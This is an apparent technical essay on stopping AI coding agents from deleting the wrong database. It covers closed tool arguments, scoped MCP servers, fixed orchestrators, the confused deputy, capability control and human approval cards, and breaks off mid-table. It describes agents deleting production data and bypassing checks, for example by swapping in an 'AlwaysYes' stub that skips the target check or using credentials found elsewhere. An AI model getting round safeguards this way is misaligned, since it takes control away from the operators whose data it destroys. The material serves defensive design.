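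Prisma made a similar choice for configuration files. During the development of Prisma 8, the program accepted outdated files with a warning, but they now "fail loudly instead of warning", according to the release notes *github prisma/orm v8.0.0-rc.4*. The configuration file can contain the database address, so if the program skipped the file and carried on, it might get an address from somewhere else.

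The error message needs care as well, since agents tend to follow any hint that will make a command succeed. Madden recalls that older Prisma errors ended by suggesting `prisma migrate reset`, while the new ones give steps for fixing the actual problem, such as planning a missing migration. For the closed tool above, a suitable message would be:

```
Refused: this tool has no argument "database_url".
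This run works on staging, and its target cannot change.
Call again without the argument, or report that the task
needs a different target.
```

The message can safely include the word "staging". Unlike with target confirmation, an agent gains nothing by copying the word, because it doesn't affect where the call goes. The message leaves out any setting or administrator's command that would remove the binding.

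### Prisma 8 without a reset command or shadow database

Prisma 8 works out a migration by comparing two versions of the contract file, and Madden writes that it does this without connecting to any database. Because it needs no shadow database, it has no field like the one that received the production address in the July 2026 deletion.

The reset command has also been removed, so nobody can call it. By contrast, the guard that Prisma (2025) added in version 6.15 fails if it doesn't detect an agent.

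Many projects don't have this protection yet. Prisma (2026) announced on 28 August that version 8 was now available as `prisma@latest`, but the *Overview* of its command-line program still describes version 8 as a release candidate and version 7 as fully supported. Version 7 has both the reset command and the shadow database, and Prisma says users of MySQL, SQL Server and CockroachDB have to stay on it for now.

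Prisma 8 still lets the caller choose the main database. Several commands, including `db migrate` and `db init`, accept an address through `--db` or read it from the configuration file. Prisma's *db update* shows that `db update`, the successor to `db push`, does the same.

Madden argues that the worst `db update` can do is move a database towards the contract. To empty the database, someone would first have to empty the contract, where a reviewer could see the change. This argument assumes that the address is right. Suppose an agent removes the table `old_orders` from the contract to try the change in development, and then runs `db update` with the production address. The command lists what it would drop and stops, because the change would destroy data. If the agent repeats the command with `-y`, which accepts the listed deletions, Prisma drops `old_orders` in production. If development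 and production have the same tables, the list is the same for both, so even reading it carefully wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Removing the reset command doesn't remove the need for an empty test database, and an agent that has the connection string can still drop the tables with its own SQL. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a process that holds those credentials. He announced a further service, the Prisma Migration Runner, to run migrations remotely so that the agent never has the database's administrator login. This would be closer to the closed form above, but it was still "coming soon" in his July article.

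### Tool servers bound to a project or session

An MCP server is a program that offers tools over the protocol. Its operator can fix the target for the whole connection, so individual calls don't have to specify it.

Railway's remote MCP server lets the user limit an agent to certain projects through OAuth, a sign-in scheme in which the user approves access in a browser. According to Railway's *scopes and user consent*, the user chooses on the consent screen which workspaces or projects to share, and the agent can access only those. An earlier version of the server's documentation described OAuth as the way to connect. The default is now Railway's command-line program, which reuses the developer's existing login, and the current documentation mentions choosing projects only for OAuth. A developer who accepts the default may therefore give the agent access to everything that login can reach.

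Even with OAuth, choosing a project doesn't restrict the agent to one environment. A Railway project can contain both staging and production, and one of Railway's example prompts asks the agent to redeploy a service "in the production environment". Railway's narrowest credentials are project tokens, which are limited to one environment, but the MCP server it built for agents rejects them because billing and audit require a user's identity.

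Abdelwahab claims that an agent can't "go rogue" on this remote server because its tools are predefined. None of the server's direct tools deletes a volume, which partly supports his claim. But the `railway-agent` tool passes a plain-language request to Railway's own agent, which has a much broader set of tools, and the caller can name any target in that request. Abdelwahab says that Railway's agent stages destructive operations for the user to review, but the server also has an `accept-deploy` tool that commits staged changes. Railway marks this tool as destructive, and a harness that respects the marking will ask the user before running it.

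A third-party server, described in Glama's directory entry *Railway Guardrail MCP*, also fixes the environment. Its tools can't change anything, except to create a new project, until a call to `railway_select_project` binds a project. If the project has both staging and production, the session can reach only staging. If it has only production, an approver has to agree before work continues. If the agent selects the project, though, every later operation depends on that choice. The server also stores the binding under the person's identity, so it is worth testing whether a selection in one session changes the target of another session the same person is running.

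Supabase's server comes closest to the closed definition. If the operator puts `project_ref`, a project's identifier, in the server's address, the server removes the tools that list or create projects and can reach only that project's resources. Supabase also offers a helper that generates tool definitions for developers' own programs. Its `projectScoped` setting removes `project_id` from the tools' inputs, so the model has no field for naming another project.

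But an operator has to ask for this. Without `project_ref`, the server can reach every project in the organisation, and the basic sample configuration in Supabase's instructions leaves it out. (Supabase's dashboard fills it in for users who copy the address from there.)

A single project can also include production. Supabase lets paying customers create branches, which are copies of a project for development, and the `merge_branch` tool applies a branch's migrations to production. The branching tools are on by default, and project scoping doesn't remove them. An operator can exclude them by limiting the server to certain groups of tools, for example with `features=database,docs`.

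None of these servers can restrict an agent that has another route to the same resource, as the PocketOS agent did, so target binding also requires limiting the agent's credentials.

### Values bound outside the model's reach

Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, an open-source server that developers run themselves, lets them fix a value in the server or in the program that calls it. In the server's configuration file, each tool typically has a `source`, such as `my-pg-instance`, which determines the database. A tool can also have a prewritten SQL statement in which the agent fills in only, for example, an airline code and a flight number. When a value depends on who is logged in, the server can take the user's identity from the login token and not from the request body.

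The other method, parameter binding, is set up in the developer's program. Google's *Core*, the guide to its Python package, explains that the developer can set an argument's value before giving the tool to the model, so the model can't change it. An example in Google's *MCP Toolbox for Databases tool for ADK*, a page about its agent-building kit, binds a region and an API key and hides both from the model.

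Parameter binding needs no change to the server's tool configuration, which Google presents as a convenience. The server's own definition therefore still includes the argument, so an agent that can run shell commands and reach the server may be able to send its own request with a different value. A value that determines the target of a destructive operation is safer in the server's configuration.

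Google also lets developers bind a parameter to a function that runs on every call. This suits an API key that expires, but it is risky for a target because a function that reads `DATABASE_URL` each time may return staging for one call and production for the next, even though the model changed nothing.

Omitting a bound value can have a similar effect. Databricks, a data-processing company, lets developers preset the `warehouse_id` for queries in their agent's code. If they don't, the system chooses a warehouse automatically. This default should do little harm, because a Databricks warehouse only supplies the computing power for a query. If a tool chose a database in the same way, a forgotten setting could cause a deletion in the wrong database.

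### One tool for many environments

Operators may object that they need one tool for many environments. An engineer investigating a fault has to compare staging with production, and a software company may have to make the same change to hundreds of customer databases. A tool bound to one target seems useless for either job, and separate copies would gradually become inconsistent with each other.

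They can keep one program and start a separate bound instance of it for each environment. With Supabase's server, and a separate project for each environment, the engineer's set-up might look like this:

```
supabase-staging:     project_ref = <staging project>
supabase-production:  project_ref = <production project>
                      read_only = true
```

Both instances run the same code, so their implementations can't diverge. The production instance can also be set to `read_only`, which makes Supabase run queries as a database user that can't write and disables the tools that change anything. The engineer's agent can then compare the two databases but delete data only in staging.

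Supabase's database group has five tools, so a single run with a separate instance for each of 200 customers' databases would give the model 1,000 tool descriptions. The orchestrator can instead use ordinary code to loop through the customers and start a separate run for each, with only that customer's instance, so no agent has to choose between customers.

If a run has two instances that can delete, the agent may still pick the wrong one. Choosing between `staging_clear_tables` and `production_clear_tables` is much the same decision as filling in an `environment` field. Separate tools are somewhat safer, because the agent chooses from a short list that someone wrote in advance, and a person reading the transcript can see the environment, which the `volumeDelete` request didn't show. But an agent that wrongly believes its task concerns production will choose the production tool, and the call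 will go through. Most of the protection comes from leaving out instances the run doesn't need. If a task requires deletions in both environments, the operator can split it into two runs or add target confirmation to each instance, with an expected value that comes from the task.

An instance can also have the wrong label. If someone gives `supabase-staging` the identifier of the production project, every call the agent means for staging will go to production, however carefully the agent chooses. The server can catch this at startup by reading the environment from the resource itself and exiting if that environment doesn't match the instance's name.

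## Fixing how the orchestrator is built

The closed tool `clear_test_tables` takes its database and login from the run record, so an agent can't redirect it with an argument. But the orchestrator writes the run record and decides which checks apply. A caller that can choose the orchestrator can therefore pick one that assigns another target or skips the checks, even if the tool's other arguments are closed.

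### A function that accepts an orchestrator

Few people would give an agent a parameter named `skip_checks`. An optional orchestrator can have the same effect, but it looks like ordinary good style:

```
clean_up(task_id, orchestrator = none):
    if orchestrator is none:
        orchestrator = Orchestrator(default settings)
    run = orchestrator.set_up(task_id)    # picks target and login
    orchestrator.check_target(run)        # refuses on a mismatch
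    orchestrator.clear_test_tables(run)
```

Callers normally omit the second argument, and the function then builds the standard orchestrator. A reviewer can see that `check_target` runs before the deletion. But the orchestrator's code determines what `check_target` does, and the caller may have written that code.

Suppose a task concerns staging, but the default settings contain the production address. The standard orchestrator refuses. The agent searches the project for a way past the error, finds a stand-in called `AlwaysYes` in the tests folder, and writes a short script:

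```
AlwaysYes is an Orchestrator, except:
    check_target(run):
        do nothing

clean_up("task-17", AlwaysYes(default settings))
```

The script clears the tables in production. The agent copied a call that works in the project's tests, so it may not have meant to defeat a safeguard.

A caller can also replace the orchestrator less directly. Some functions accept a factory (a function that builds the orchestrator) or the factory's name as text, such as `"tests.helpers:make_orchestrator"`. Others always build the standard orchestrator but let the caller supply its settings, which may include `check_target: false`.

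A call over the Model Context Protocol (MCP) carries text, numbers and similar data, so an agent that has only MCP tools can't pass `AlwaysYes` itself. It can still pass the name of a factory or the path to a settings file. A coding agent with a shell can pass any of these, because it can write a program that imports `clean_up`.

### Building the orchestrator inside the server

The corrected version splits the function in two and builds the orchestrator before any agent connects:

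```
# core: the server does not offer this function as a tool
clean_up_with(orchestrator, task_id):
    run = orchestrator.set_up(task_id)
    orchestrator.check_target(run)
    orchestrator.clear_test_tables(run)

# server: the operator starts this program
settings = read "/srv/cleanup/settings"
for each name in [environment, run_records, login]:
    if settings has no value for name:
        stop, and report the missing name
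orchestrator = Orchestrator(settings)

tool clean_up(task_id):                   # refuses any other argument
    clean_up_with(orchestrator, task_id)
```

The agent can call only `clean_up`, with a task identifier. The server's code specifies the orchestrator class and reads the settings from a fixed path. If the server took that path from an inherited environment variable, whoever set the variable would choose the settings.

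Someone other than the author should review every change to the settings file before the operator installs it. Reviewers can miss a wrong address, so `check_target` is still needed.

Callers sometimes have good reasons to vary a run, for example to clear only one table. A parameter for this is safe if it can only narrow the run. The server should go ahead only if the settings allow every table the caller requests. If they allow `test_users` and `test_orders`, a request for `test_users` succeeds, but a request for both `test_users` and `users` fails. An `extra_tables` parameter could widen the run, so any extra tables should be listed in the settings file instead.

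### Substitutes for testing

Programmers usually add the optional orchestrator parameter for tests, which can't run against real customer data and may need to simulate a failed login or a missing run record. Tests still need the parameter after it is removed from `clean_up`, so `clean_up_with` keeps it. Tests call `clean_up_with` directly, and agents can't reach it because the server doesn't offer it as a tool.

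The tests should use the real orchestrator with a temporary database and replace as little else as possible. A test with `AlwaysYes` can show that the deletion works, but it doesn't test the check. One test should label the database `production`, expect a refusal and count the rows to verify that none were deleted. Another should label it `staging` and expect the rows to be deleted.

The test code should create the temporary database itself and never read an address from a setting. In the Lemos deletion, the test setting held the live address, so a separate entry point for tests would not have helped if it had used the same setting.

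The stand-ins should also be absent from the installed server. If the operator installs the core and the server without the tests folder, no argument or setting can select `AlwaysYes`. A `TEST_MODE=1` variable that switches stand-ins on would bring the problem back, like the Rails variable that turns off the environment check.

Missing settings need the same care. If the operator forgets `login` and the server falls back to a simulated database, the agent receives "cleared test tables" although no real tables were cleared. If `environment` is missing and the default is "any", every target passes the check. *Robust Composition*, Miller's (2006) doctoral thesis on secure programming, gives two rules that apply here. A component that can't fulfil its purpose must prevent progress that assumes it succeeded, and where possible it should stop and report the problem to those concerned. The corrected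 server follows both rules by exiting before it offers any tool.

Tests can cover the server's few lines as well. One can start the server with each required setting missing in turn and check that it exits. A second can start it with all the required settings and check that it offers one tool with one argument. The second test fails if a programmer later restores the optional orchestrator.

### The confused deputy

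Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a program that overwrote the wrong file because of a name its caller supplied. His company, Tymshare, rented out time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics in its own directory, `SYSX`, and Tymshare had given it permission to write any file there.

The same directory also held the billing records, in the file `(SYSX)BILL`. A user gave that name as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler passed it to the operating system. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system opened the file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

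Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted with authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare. It was supposed to use Tymshare's authority only for the statistics, but it had no way to specify this when it opened a file. Similarly, if `clean_up` runs in a server and accepts a factory's name, code supplied by the caller runs with the server login's permission to delete.

Blocking specific names or directories doesn't work well. Hardy points out that the compiler couldn't refuse every name in another directory, because users had good reasons to write there. Refusing only `(SYSX)BILL` wouldn't have been enough either, because `SYSX` held other sensitive files and would gain more. A server that refuses orchestrators called `AlwaysYes` has the same weakness, because the next stand-in will have another name.

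Hardy also asks when the compiler's code became wrong. It was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare added the licence. The optional orchestrator has a similar history. On a developer's laptop with a login to a disposable database, it gives the caller no new access. It becomes dangerous when someone installs the same function, unchanged, in a server with a production login. A review of changed code won't catch this, so whenever a team gives a program a new credential, it should look for components that callers can supply.

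Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers capabilities, which are unforgeable references that name a resource and grant the right to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, compare a capability to a ticket. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. The user couldn't supply a capability for the billing file without already having one.

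Unix allows a similar arrangement. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, describes a launcher with limited authority that opens the debugging file and passes the compiler a file descriptor, a number that stands for the open file, so the compiler never handles the file's name. An orchestrator can likewise open the right database and give the tool only that connection.

Hardy leaves it as an exercise to show that access lists, which record who may use each resource, don't solve the problem. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved formally in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control and object capabilities are fundamentally different.

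Programmers may object that the open version of `clean_up` is closer to Hardy's solution than the corrected one. The open version receives what it needs as an argument. This practice, called dependency injection, makes a function's dependencies visible and easy to replace. Hardy's compiler likewise receives a capability as an argument.

The party whose authority an argument carries should supply that argument. In Hardy's example, the user supplies the capability for the user's own output, and Tymshare supplies the one for its own statistics. The orchestrator uses the operator's login, so the operator should supply the orchestrator. A caller that supplies both its own orchestrator and its own login doesn't create a confused-deputy problem.

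### How references spread

Miller works out what a programming language needs to support capabilities. In his object-capability model, a program consists of objects that hold references to one another, and one object can affect another only by sending a message over a reference it holds. He lists every way an object, Bob, can get a reference to another, Carol, sometimes involving a third object, Alice.

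| Route | Miller's rule | Corrected server |
|---|---|---|
| Initial conditions | Bob refers to Carol from the start | The server has access to its settings and login before any agent connects |
| Parenthood | Bob creates Carol and is at first the only object that refers to her | The server creates the orchestrator and gives the agent no reference to it |
| Endowment | Alice creates Bob with a reference to Carol already inside | The server creates the `clean_up` tool with the orchestrator already inside |
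| Introduction | Alice sends Bob a message that contains a reference to Carol | `clean_up` accepts only a task identifier, so no caller can introduce another orchestrator |

The orchestrator is the one thing that should come by endowment, but the open function supplies it by introduction. Miller notes a related weakness in the language Smalltalk, where a program first creates an object and then sends it a message to initialise it. Any client of the object can send that message again unless the object checks for a repeat. A server with a `set_orchestrator` function has this weakness even if none of its tools takes an orchestrator as an argument.

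The rules hold only if the language enforces them. C++ falls outside the model because a program can turn a number into a pointer. Java does too, because its shared static variables let objects affect each other without a reference. Python doesn't enforce the rules either, so any code running inside a Python server can replace `check_target` with a function that does nothing. The agent's code must therefore run in a different process from the server, so that it can reach the server only through tool calls.

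`task_id` is still only a name that the server looks up with its own authority. If the server didn't check that the run belongs to the calling session, it could become a confused deputy again. A secret token would be closer to a true capability than `task_id` is, but the harness should hold the token, because a model can copy any text it sees.

### Least privilege, fail-safe defaults and complete mediation

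In the first part of their paper, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for systems that many people share. Three of them apply directly to the corrected function.

Least privilege means every program should have only the privileges its job requires. The orchestrator's login should therefore only be able to clear the test tables, and the agent needs no database login. Saltzer and Schroeder add that least privilege reduces the number of programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. An auditor of the corrected version can concentrate on one small server, but in the open version they would also have to read every orchestrator a caller might supply.

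Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. A mistake in a rule that grants access usually causes a refusal, which somebody soon notices, while a mistake in a rule that forbids access lets something through, which nobody may notice in normal use. The corrected server follows this principle by exiting when a setting is missing. `Orchestrator` should follow it too, so that a run without an assigned target gets no database.

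Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder extend this to initialisation, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, which programmers most easily forget. A nightly script that empties old test tables should go through `check_target`, as the agent's calls do. Saltzer and Schroeder are also wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, since permissions may have changed. The server can keep one orchestrator from startup, but the orchestrator should reread the run record for each call, because the run may have ended.

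Another of their principles seems to support the open version. They recommend providing a new function as a library procedure where possible, rather than as a mechanism everyone has to share, so that users who distrust it can substitute their own. This makes sense when a faulty procedure harms only the person who uses it. But `check_target` protects the database's owner from the caller's mistakes, so the caller shouldn't be the one to replace it.

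### Capability control in AI safety

AI safety researchers use "capability" differently, to mean what a system can do. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divides the ways of controlling an advanced AI into two groups, motivation selection and capability control. Motivation selection tries to give the system good goals. The reading guide *Superintelligence 13* summarizes capability control as "avoiding bad outcomes through limiting what an AI can do".

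The corrected server is a small example of capability control. Its limits are the same whether the agent is mistaken, manipulated or deliberately trying to delete customer data, so the operator doesn't need to find out which.

It also matters when the orchestrator is built. If the operator builds it after the agent has started, from files the agent may already have changed, the agent has had a chance to choose its own limits. This is a much more ordinary version of a problem Bostrom raises about superintelligence. According to an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he wants controls in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because it may be impossible to constrain afterwards.

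Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examine a much stricter limit in *Thinking inside the box*. Their "Oracle AI" acts on the world only by answering questions, and they find that controlling even this system is a considerable challenge. One difficulty also applies to the orchestrator. An agent that can't edit the settings can still tell a developer, "To fix this error, set `environment` to `production`." If the developer does so without checking, the limit fails even though the server worked as intended.

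### Keeping code and settings out of the agent's reach

A fixed constructor controls only the calls that go through it. An agent can avoid it by changing what it builds, or by starting another program that reaches the database directly.

Miller's distinction between permission and authority helps find such routes. Bob has permission to write to a file if the system lets him write to it directly. He has authority over the file if he can get it changed by any route, for example because Alice may write to it and writes whatever Bob asks. Suppose an agent has no database login but can edit `/srv/cleanup/settings`. A list of database permissions wouldn't reveal that the agent can cause deletions, but at the next restart the server reads the agent's settings and deletes on its behalf.

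Saltzer and Schroeder describe how to look for this. To find out whether a user named O'Hara could access a file, it isn't enough to check his current access. One also has to ask whether he can change the rule about who has access, then whether he can change who may change that rule, and so on. For the cleanup server, the questions lead to five places:

| What the agent can change | What it gains | Safer arrangement |
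|---|---|---|
| The settings file | Another environment or login after a restart | Only the operator's account can write the file |
| The server's code or a package it imports | A `check_target` that does nothing | The server runs an installed copy, outside the agent's working folder |
| The command that starts the server | Another program or settings file | The operator starts the server, not the agent's harness |
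| The run records | Production as the assigned target | Only the orchestrator can write them |
| The release process | Its own code change, installed automatically | Another person has to approve the change |

The second row is hard to apply to coding agents, because improving the server may be part of their job. The agent can edit a working copy and run it with a login to a disposable database. The installed copy, which has the real login, should change only after someone has reviewed the new version.

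Running the server as a separate process under the developer's own account gives little protection. Miller points out that programs normally run with all of their user's authority, so programs under one account can't usefully protect themselves from each other. An agent with a shell on a developer's laptop may be able to rewrite the server's files, stop it and start another copy. The server needs to run under a different user account or, better, on a different machine.

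Even then, an agent that finds a suitable credential elsewhere can bypass the server, as the PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's predefined tools.

### Agent runtimes in 2026

Several papers from 2026 apply these ideas to the software that runs agents. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes an open-source runtime that developers can embed in their own applications. The model only proposes a tool call, and the runtime decides whether to allow it, refuse it or ask for confirmation. The paper assumes that the host application and the enforcement code are trustworthy, and it doesn't claim to protect a compromised host. That assumption fails if an agent can edit the program that sets up Agentao. Whether an agent can do so depends partly on how the developer configures Agentao's sandbox for shell commands, which is optional.

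Agentao lets plug-ins inspect a call before it runs. Jin and colleagues write that these hooks can refuse the call, require confirmation or add restrictions, so a project can adapt the runtime without replacing its checks. Agentao also applies a run's own refusals before the host's general rules, so a broad permission can't override them.

The last step of their decision procedure is weaker. If a call to a known tool matches no rule, Agentao allows it unless the tool's author has marked it as needing confirmation. So if a deletion tool's author forgets the mark and no rule covers the call, the tool runs. Jin and colleagues describe the procedure as conservative, and it does refuse malformed calls and unknown tools, but under Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults it would refuse this call too.

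Agents that start other agents raise the orchestrator problem in a new form, because the parent agent may choose the child's tools and settings. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that each agent in a chain should have only the permissions that everyone before it also has. If *A*₁ to *A*ₙ are the sets of permissions along the chain, the last agent gets their intersection:

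*A* = *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ

Suppose a user is allowed to delete in staging and production but gives a planning agent permission to delete only in staging. If the planning agent starts a second agent with settings that list both environments, the second agent can still delete only in staging.

Tallam's design limits what agents do, whatever their internal behaviour, but Tallam assumes in the threat model that the component making the decisions is secure. Tallam reports that in a trial implementation of this component, the permissions narrowed correctly every time and each decision took less than ten microseconds. The trial shows that the calculation works, but it didn't include a live agent benchmark to test whether agents can get around it.

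Plug-ins can also create the factory problem. If an orchestrator loads every plug-in in a folder and the agent can write to that folder, the agent can supply code to the orchestrator without any parameter. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, warn that each extension to OpenClaw, an open-source agent, adds code and permissions to the part of the system that has to be trustworthy. The paper, which offers a design framework but no experiments, also notes that agents can delete the wrong files because a goal was vague, even when there is no attacker.

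*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, in which the client program sends the limits with each call. The model asks for a tool call, and ordinary code in the client compares the tool's known effects with the user's policy. If the policy allows the call, the client sends it to the tool server with sandbox settings, such as the one folder where the tool may write. The model doesn't write these settings, so sending them with the call doesn't let it loosen the limits.

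The tool server could still ignore or change the settings, so Adam and colleagues analyse the tool's code in advance. They reject the code if it might change the settings, or if it writes files or uses the network outside a sandbox without the policy's permission. The client also needs proof that the server is running the analysed code. They have tried the analysis on one real tool server, where it verified the sandboxes and found effects that no sandbox covered.

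They also expect users to switch off blanket restrictions, such as a sandbox with no network access, as soon as these get in the way. Users have the same incentive to bypass a fixed orchestrator. If the settings file takes a week to change, a developer with a legitimate task may give the agent a production login instead, and the agent will not need to call `clean_up`.

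## Having a person approve the exact action

The cleanup server deletes only in the environment specified in its settings, but somebody had to choose that environment. For a nightly job, an operator can choose once and write it down. Many of the tasks developers give agents come up only once. The developer types a sentence or two into a coding assistant, nobody writes a run record, and only the developer knows which database they meant.

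The strongest argument for human approval is that the person who set the task can compare the real target with what they meant. An automatic check compares it with something written earlier, which may be missing, out of date or copied from the wrong place. A person can also notice when a deletion makes no sense. If the PocketOS agent had asked to delete a storage volume, someone who had given it only a routine task would probably have wondered why, whichever environment the volume was in.

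In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) cite a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval. They argue that approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval itself and if the approval covers exactly the action that runs. The second condition resembles European rules for remote payments, which tie the code a customer enters to the amount and the payee, require the customer to see both, and make the code invalid if either changes.

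### What the approver has to see

A person approving a destructive call needs to know the operation, the resolved target, the environment and the effect. The raw `volumeDelete` request from the PocketOS incident would not have told Crane the last two. A useful card for it might look like this (the names and the number of backups are invented):

```
Operation:    delete a storage volume (volumeDelete)
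Target:       "postgres-data", volume 3d2c42fb-...
Environment:  production
Effect:       erases the live bookings database
              and 14 backups listed with the volume
```

The effect needs its own line on the card because an operation's name can mislead. Hardly anyone would refuse `prisma migrate diff` if the card described it as comparing two schemas, but many would if it said "Empty the database at this address, then compare."

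The approval request must show the resolved target. A developer who approves a command containing `--db "$DATABASE_URL"` sees only the variable's name, which is the same whether it holds the address of staging or production.

All of this should come from the pending call and the host's records, not from the agent's description, because even an honest agent can be mistaken about its target and pass that mistake on to the approver. If the PocketOS agent's later explanation is accurate, it would have asked Crane for permission to delete a staging volume, and he might well have agreed.

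Kodathala and colleagues compared the two kinds of request by having 15 current language models act as approvers for 23 requests that departed from the user's task and 11 harmless ones. In one case, the user asked the agent to email a report to a manager, and the agent added a hidden copy to another address. All 15 models approved the email when they saw only the agent's description, and all 15 refused it when they saw a card generated from the call. Across the 23 requests that departed from the task, the refusal rate was 30% with the description and 98% with the card.

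The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they saw the card, compared with none when they saw the description. Placeholder text in the test messages caused most of these refusals. Excluding those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. Because the approvers were models, these results show that the card contained the information needed to catch the error, but not how often a person would catch it.

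The card can also include the agent's explanation, in a box marked as untrusted. Including it made little difference to the 15 models. But in a separate simulation, an approver who believed the explanation whenever it appeared let through 54% of attacks, with or without the card's other information. Removing the explanation cut this to 5%. It seems safer to leave the explanation out, or at least hide it until the person asks for it.

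Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built a similar card for agents that operate a web browser. When a click would send, pay or delete something, ordinary code reads the form behind the button and extracts the destination, the recipient and the amount. If a button labelled "Save draft" would make a transfer, the card shows the transfer. The card appears in the browser's own interface, which the web page can't alter, and refusal is the default. It also warns about a recipient or an amount the user never mentioned. A card for deletions could give the same warning when the target is production but the user mentioned only staging.

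Irshad and colleagues tested the card in 24 scenarios. Their abstract reports that 68% to 100% of attacks succeeded without it, depending on the model, and none succeeded with it, while agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks. Their introduction gives the first range as 80% to 100%. A program played the user, so the finding that no attacks succeeded with the card again depends on an approver who reads it.

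### Binding the approval to the call

A good card is little use if a different call runs afterwards. Approval binding makes an approval valid only for the action that the person saw. Suppose a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools, handles the approvals:

1. The gateway takes the complete call, fixes every argument and resolves the target to a lasting identifier, as in target confirmation.
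2. It builds the card from the resolved call and shows it to the person.
3. If the person agrees, it records the approval with the resolved call, an expiry time and a number that it never reuses.
4. When the agent asks to go ahead, it resolves the target again and compares the result with the record. If anything differs, it refuses and the person has to approve a new card.
5. It marks the approval as used in the same step that runs the call.
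6. If nobody uses the approval before the expiry time, it lapses.

Each approval should cover only one run, even if the next run has the same arguments. A developer may approve emptying `test_users` on Monday, then load data for a customer demonstration into the same table on Tuesday. Reusing Monday's approval after that would delete the demonstration data.

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway of this kind, ASU (Agent Step-Up), to test against other designs. It writes each call in a standard form, so that the same call always produces the same text, and computes a fingerprint:

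*h* = SHA-256(standard form of the call)

The user's phone signs a message containing *h* and the approval's number, and ASU then runs the stored call. If the agent changes any argument the second time, the fingerprint no longer matches *h* and nothing runs. In tests on a laptop, ASU took about 3.5 milliseconds to process a call that needed approval, not counting network delays or the time the person took to decide.

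Confirming by text message or email, as Crane suggests, would also move the person's answer off the agent's machine. In these experiments, using a phone made no measurable difference compared with a trusted card on the agent's own computer, but the agent never controlled that computer's display. The case for a separate device therefore depends on what an agent with a shell could reach on a laptop, which the experiments didn't test.

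Many harnesses have an option to "allow similar" calls in future, which weakens the binding. ASU's version still fixes the recipients, accounts and paths, and limits the number of uses. Even so, in one simulated scenario the option raised the attack success rate against a careless approver from 30% to 70%, because one careless click also approved later calls.

### When the target changes after approval

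Suppose a company has two copies of its database server, `blue` and `green`. Customers use `blue`, and `green` is idle. At 14:02 an agent asks to empty `green`, and the card correctly shows that no customers are using it. The developer approves at 14:05. At 14:06 a colleague releases a new version of the product, which moves all customers to `green`. At 14:07 the agent runs the deletion and empties the database that customers are now using.

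Neither the call nor the server's identifier has changed, so checking them against the approval finds nothing wrong. But the approval also depended on `green` being idle, and it no longer is. To catch this, the gateway has to record that condition with the approval and check it again before the deletion. It also has to prevent the colleague's release from happening between that check and the deletion, for example by running the check and the deletion in one transaction or under one lock.

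Programmers call this gap time-of-check to time-of-use. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for it in 66 office, banking and travel tasks from a benchmark for agents. In 56 of them, an earlier tool call read something that a later call assumed was still true. They then combined pairs of calls into single tools, which cut the average gap in one set of tasks from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. The experiment used GPT-4o, and newer models may take more or less time between calls. Waiting for human approval usually makes the gap much longer, because the person may be in a meeting. Combining calls can't remove that wait, so the last check has to come after the person approves.

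### Commit-time authorization

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, turns this last check into a general rule called commit-time authorization. When a change is about to become permanent, at least one complete and current justification must cover it. For the deletion on `green`, the justification would have five parts:

| Part | What must be true at the moment of deletion |
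|---|---|
| Live grant | Nobody has withdrawn the approval |
| Current premises | `green` is still idle |
| Finished dependencies | The backup that had to come first is complete |
| Exact binding | The call empties the approved tables on `green` |
| Eligible path | Nobody has cancelled the run |

A single justification has to satisfy all five parts. Suppose a developer approved emptying `green` as it stood on Monday, and that approval is still live. A second approval covered Tuesday's contents, but the developer withdrew it. If a program checks separately whether any approval is live and whether any approval matches Tuesday's contents, both checks pass, although no live approval covers Tuesday's database. The rule is ∃*J* ∀*part* (some justification *J* satisfies every part), but this program checks only ∀*part* ∃*J* (for every part, some justification satisfies it).

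The service that makes the change checks the justification in the same transaction as the change. If a different service keeps the approvals, that service issues a reservation that covers only the exact action, works once and soon expires. The database service uses up the reservation as it deletes the data. Withdrawing the approval after the reservation has been issued may not stop the deletion, so a shorter expiry time reduces the risk. Santos-Grueiro has machine-checked proofs that the design works in a formal model. The proofs assume that the policy lists every relevant fact and that every protected change goes through the check.

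Real products have failed in both ways that the rule addresses. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for flaws that have since been fixed in OpenClaw (13), Cursor (2) and Claude Code (2). In 12, the approval was too loose, and the product did something it hadn't covered, although nothing had changed in the meantime. At least four of these involved the wrong place, such as a different directory or machine. In the other 5, the product still relied on the approval after a fact it depended on had changed, such as the contents of a script. The advisories don't show how common either failure is, because the selection rules left out other kinds of approval problem and most of the cases come from one product.

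Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice that an approval no longer holds. Their instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions held. During each task, the test withdrew the approval or changed one of its conditions. Some agents received no signal, some received a notice, and some had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often agents completed the task with an unauthorised change when the service lacked the final check.

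| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
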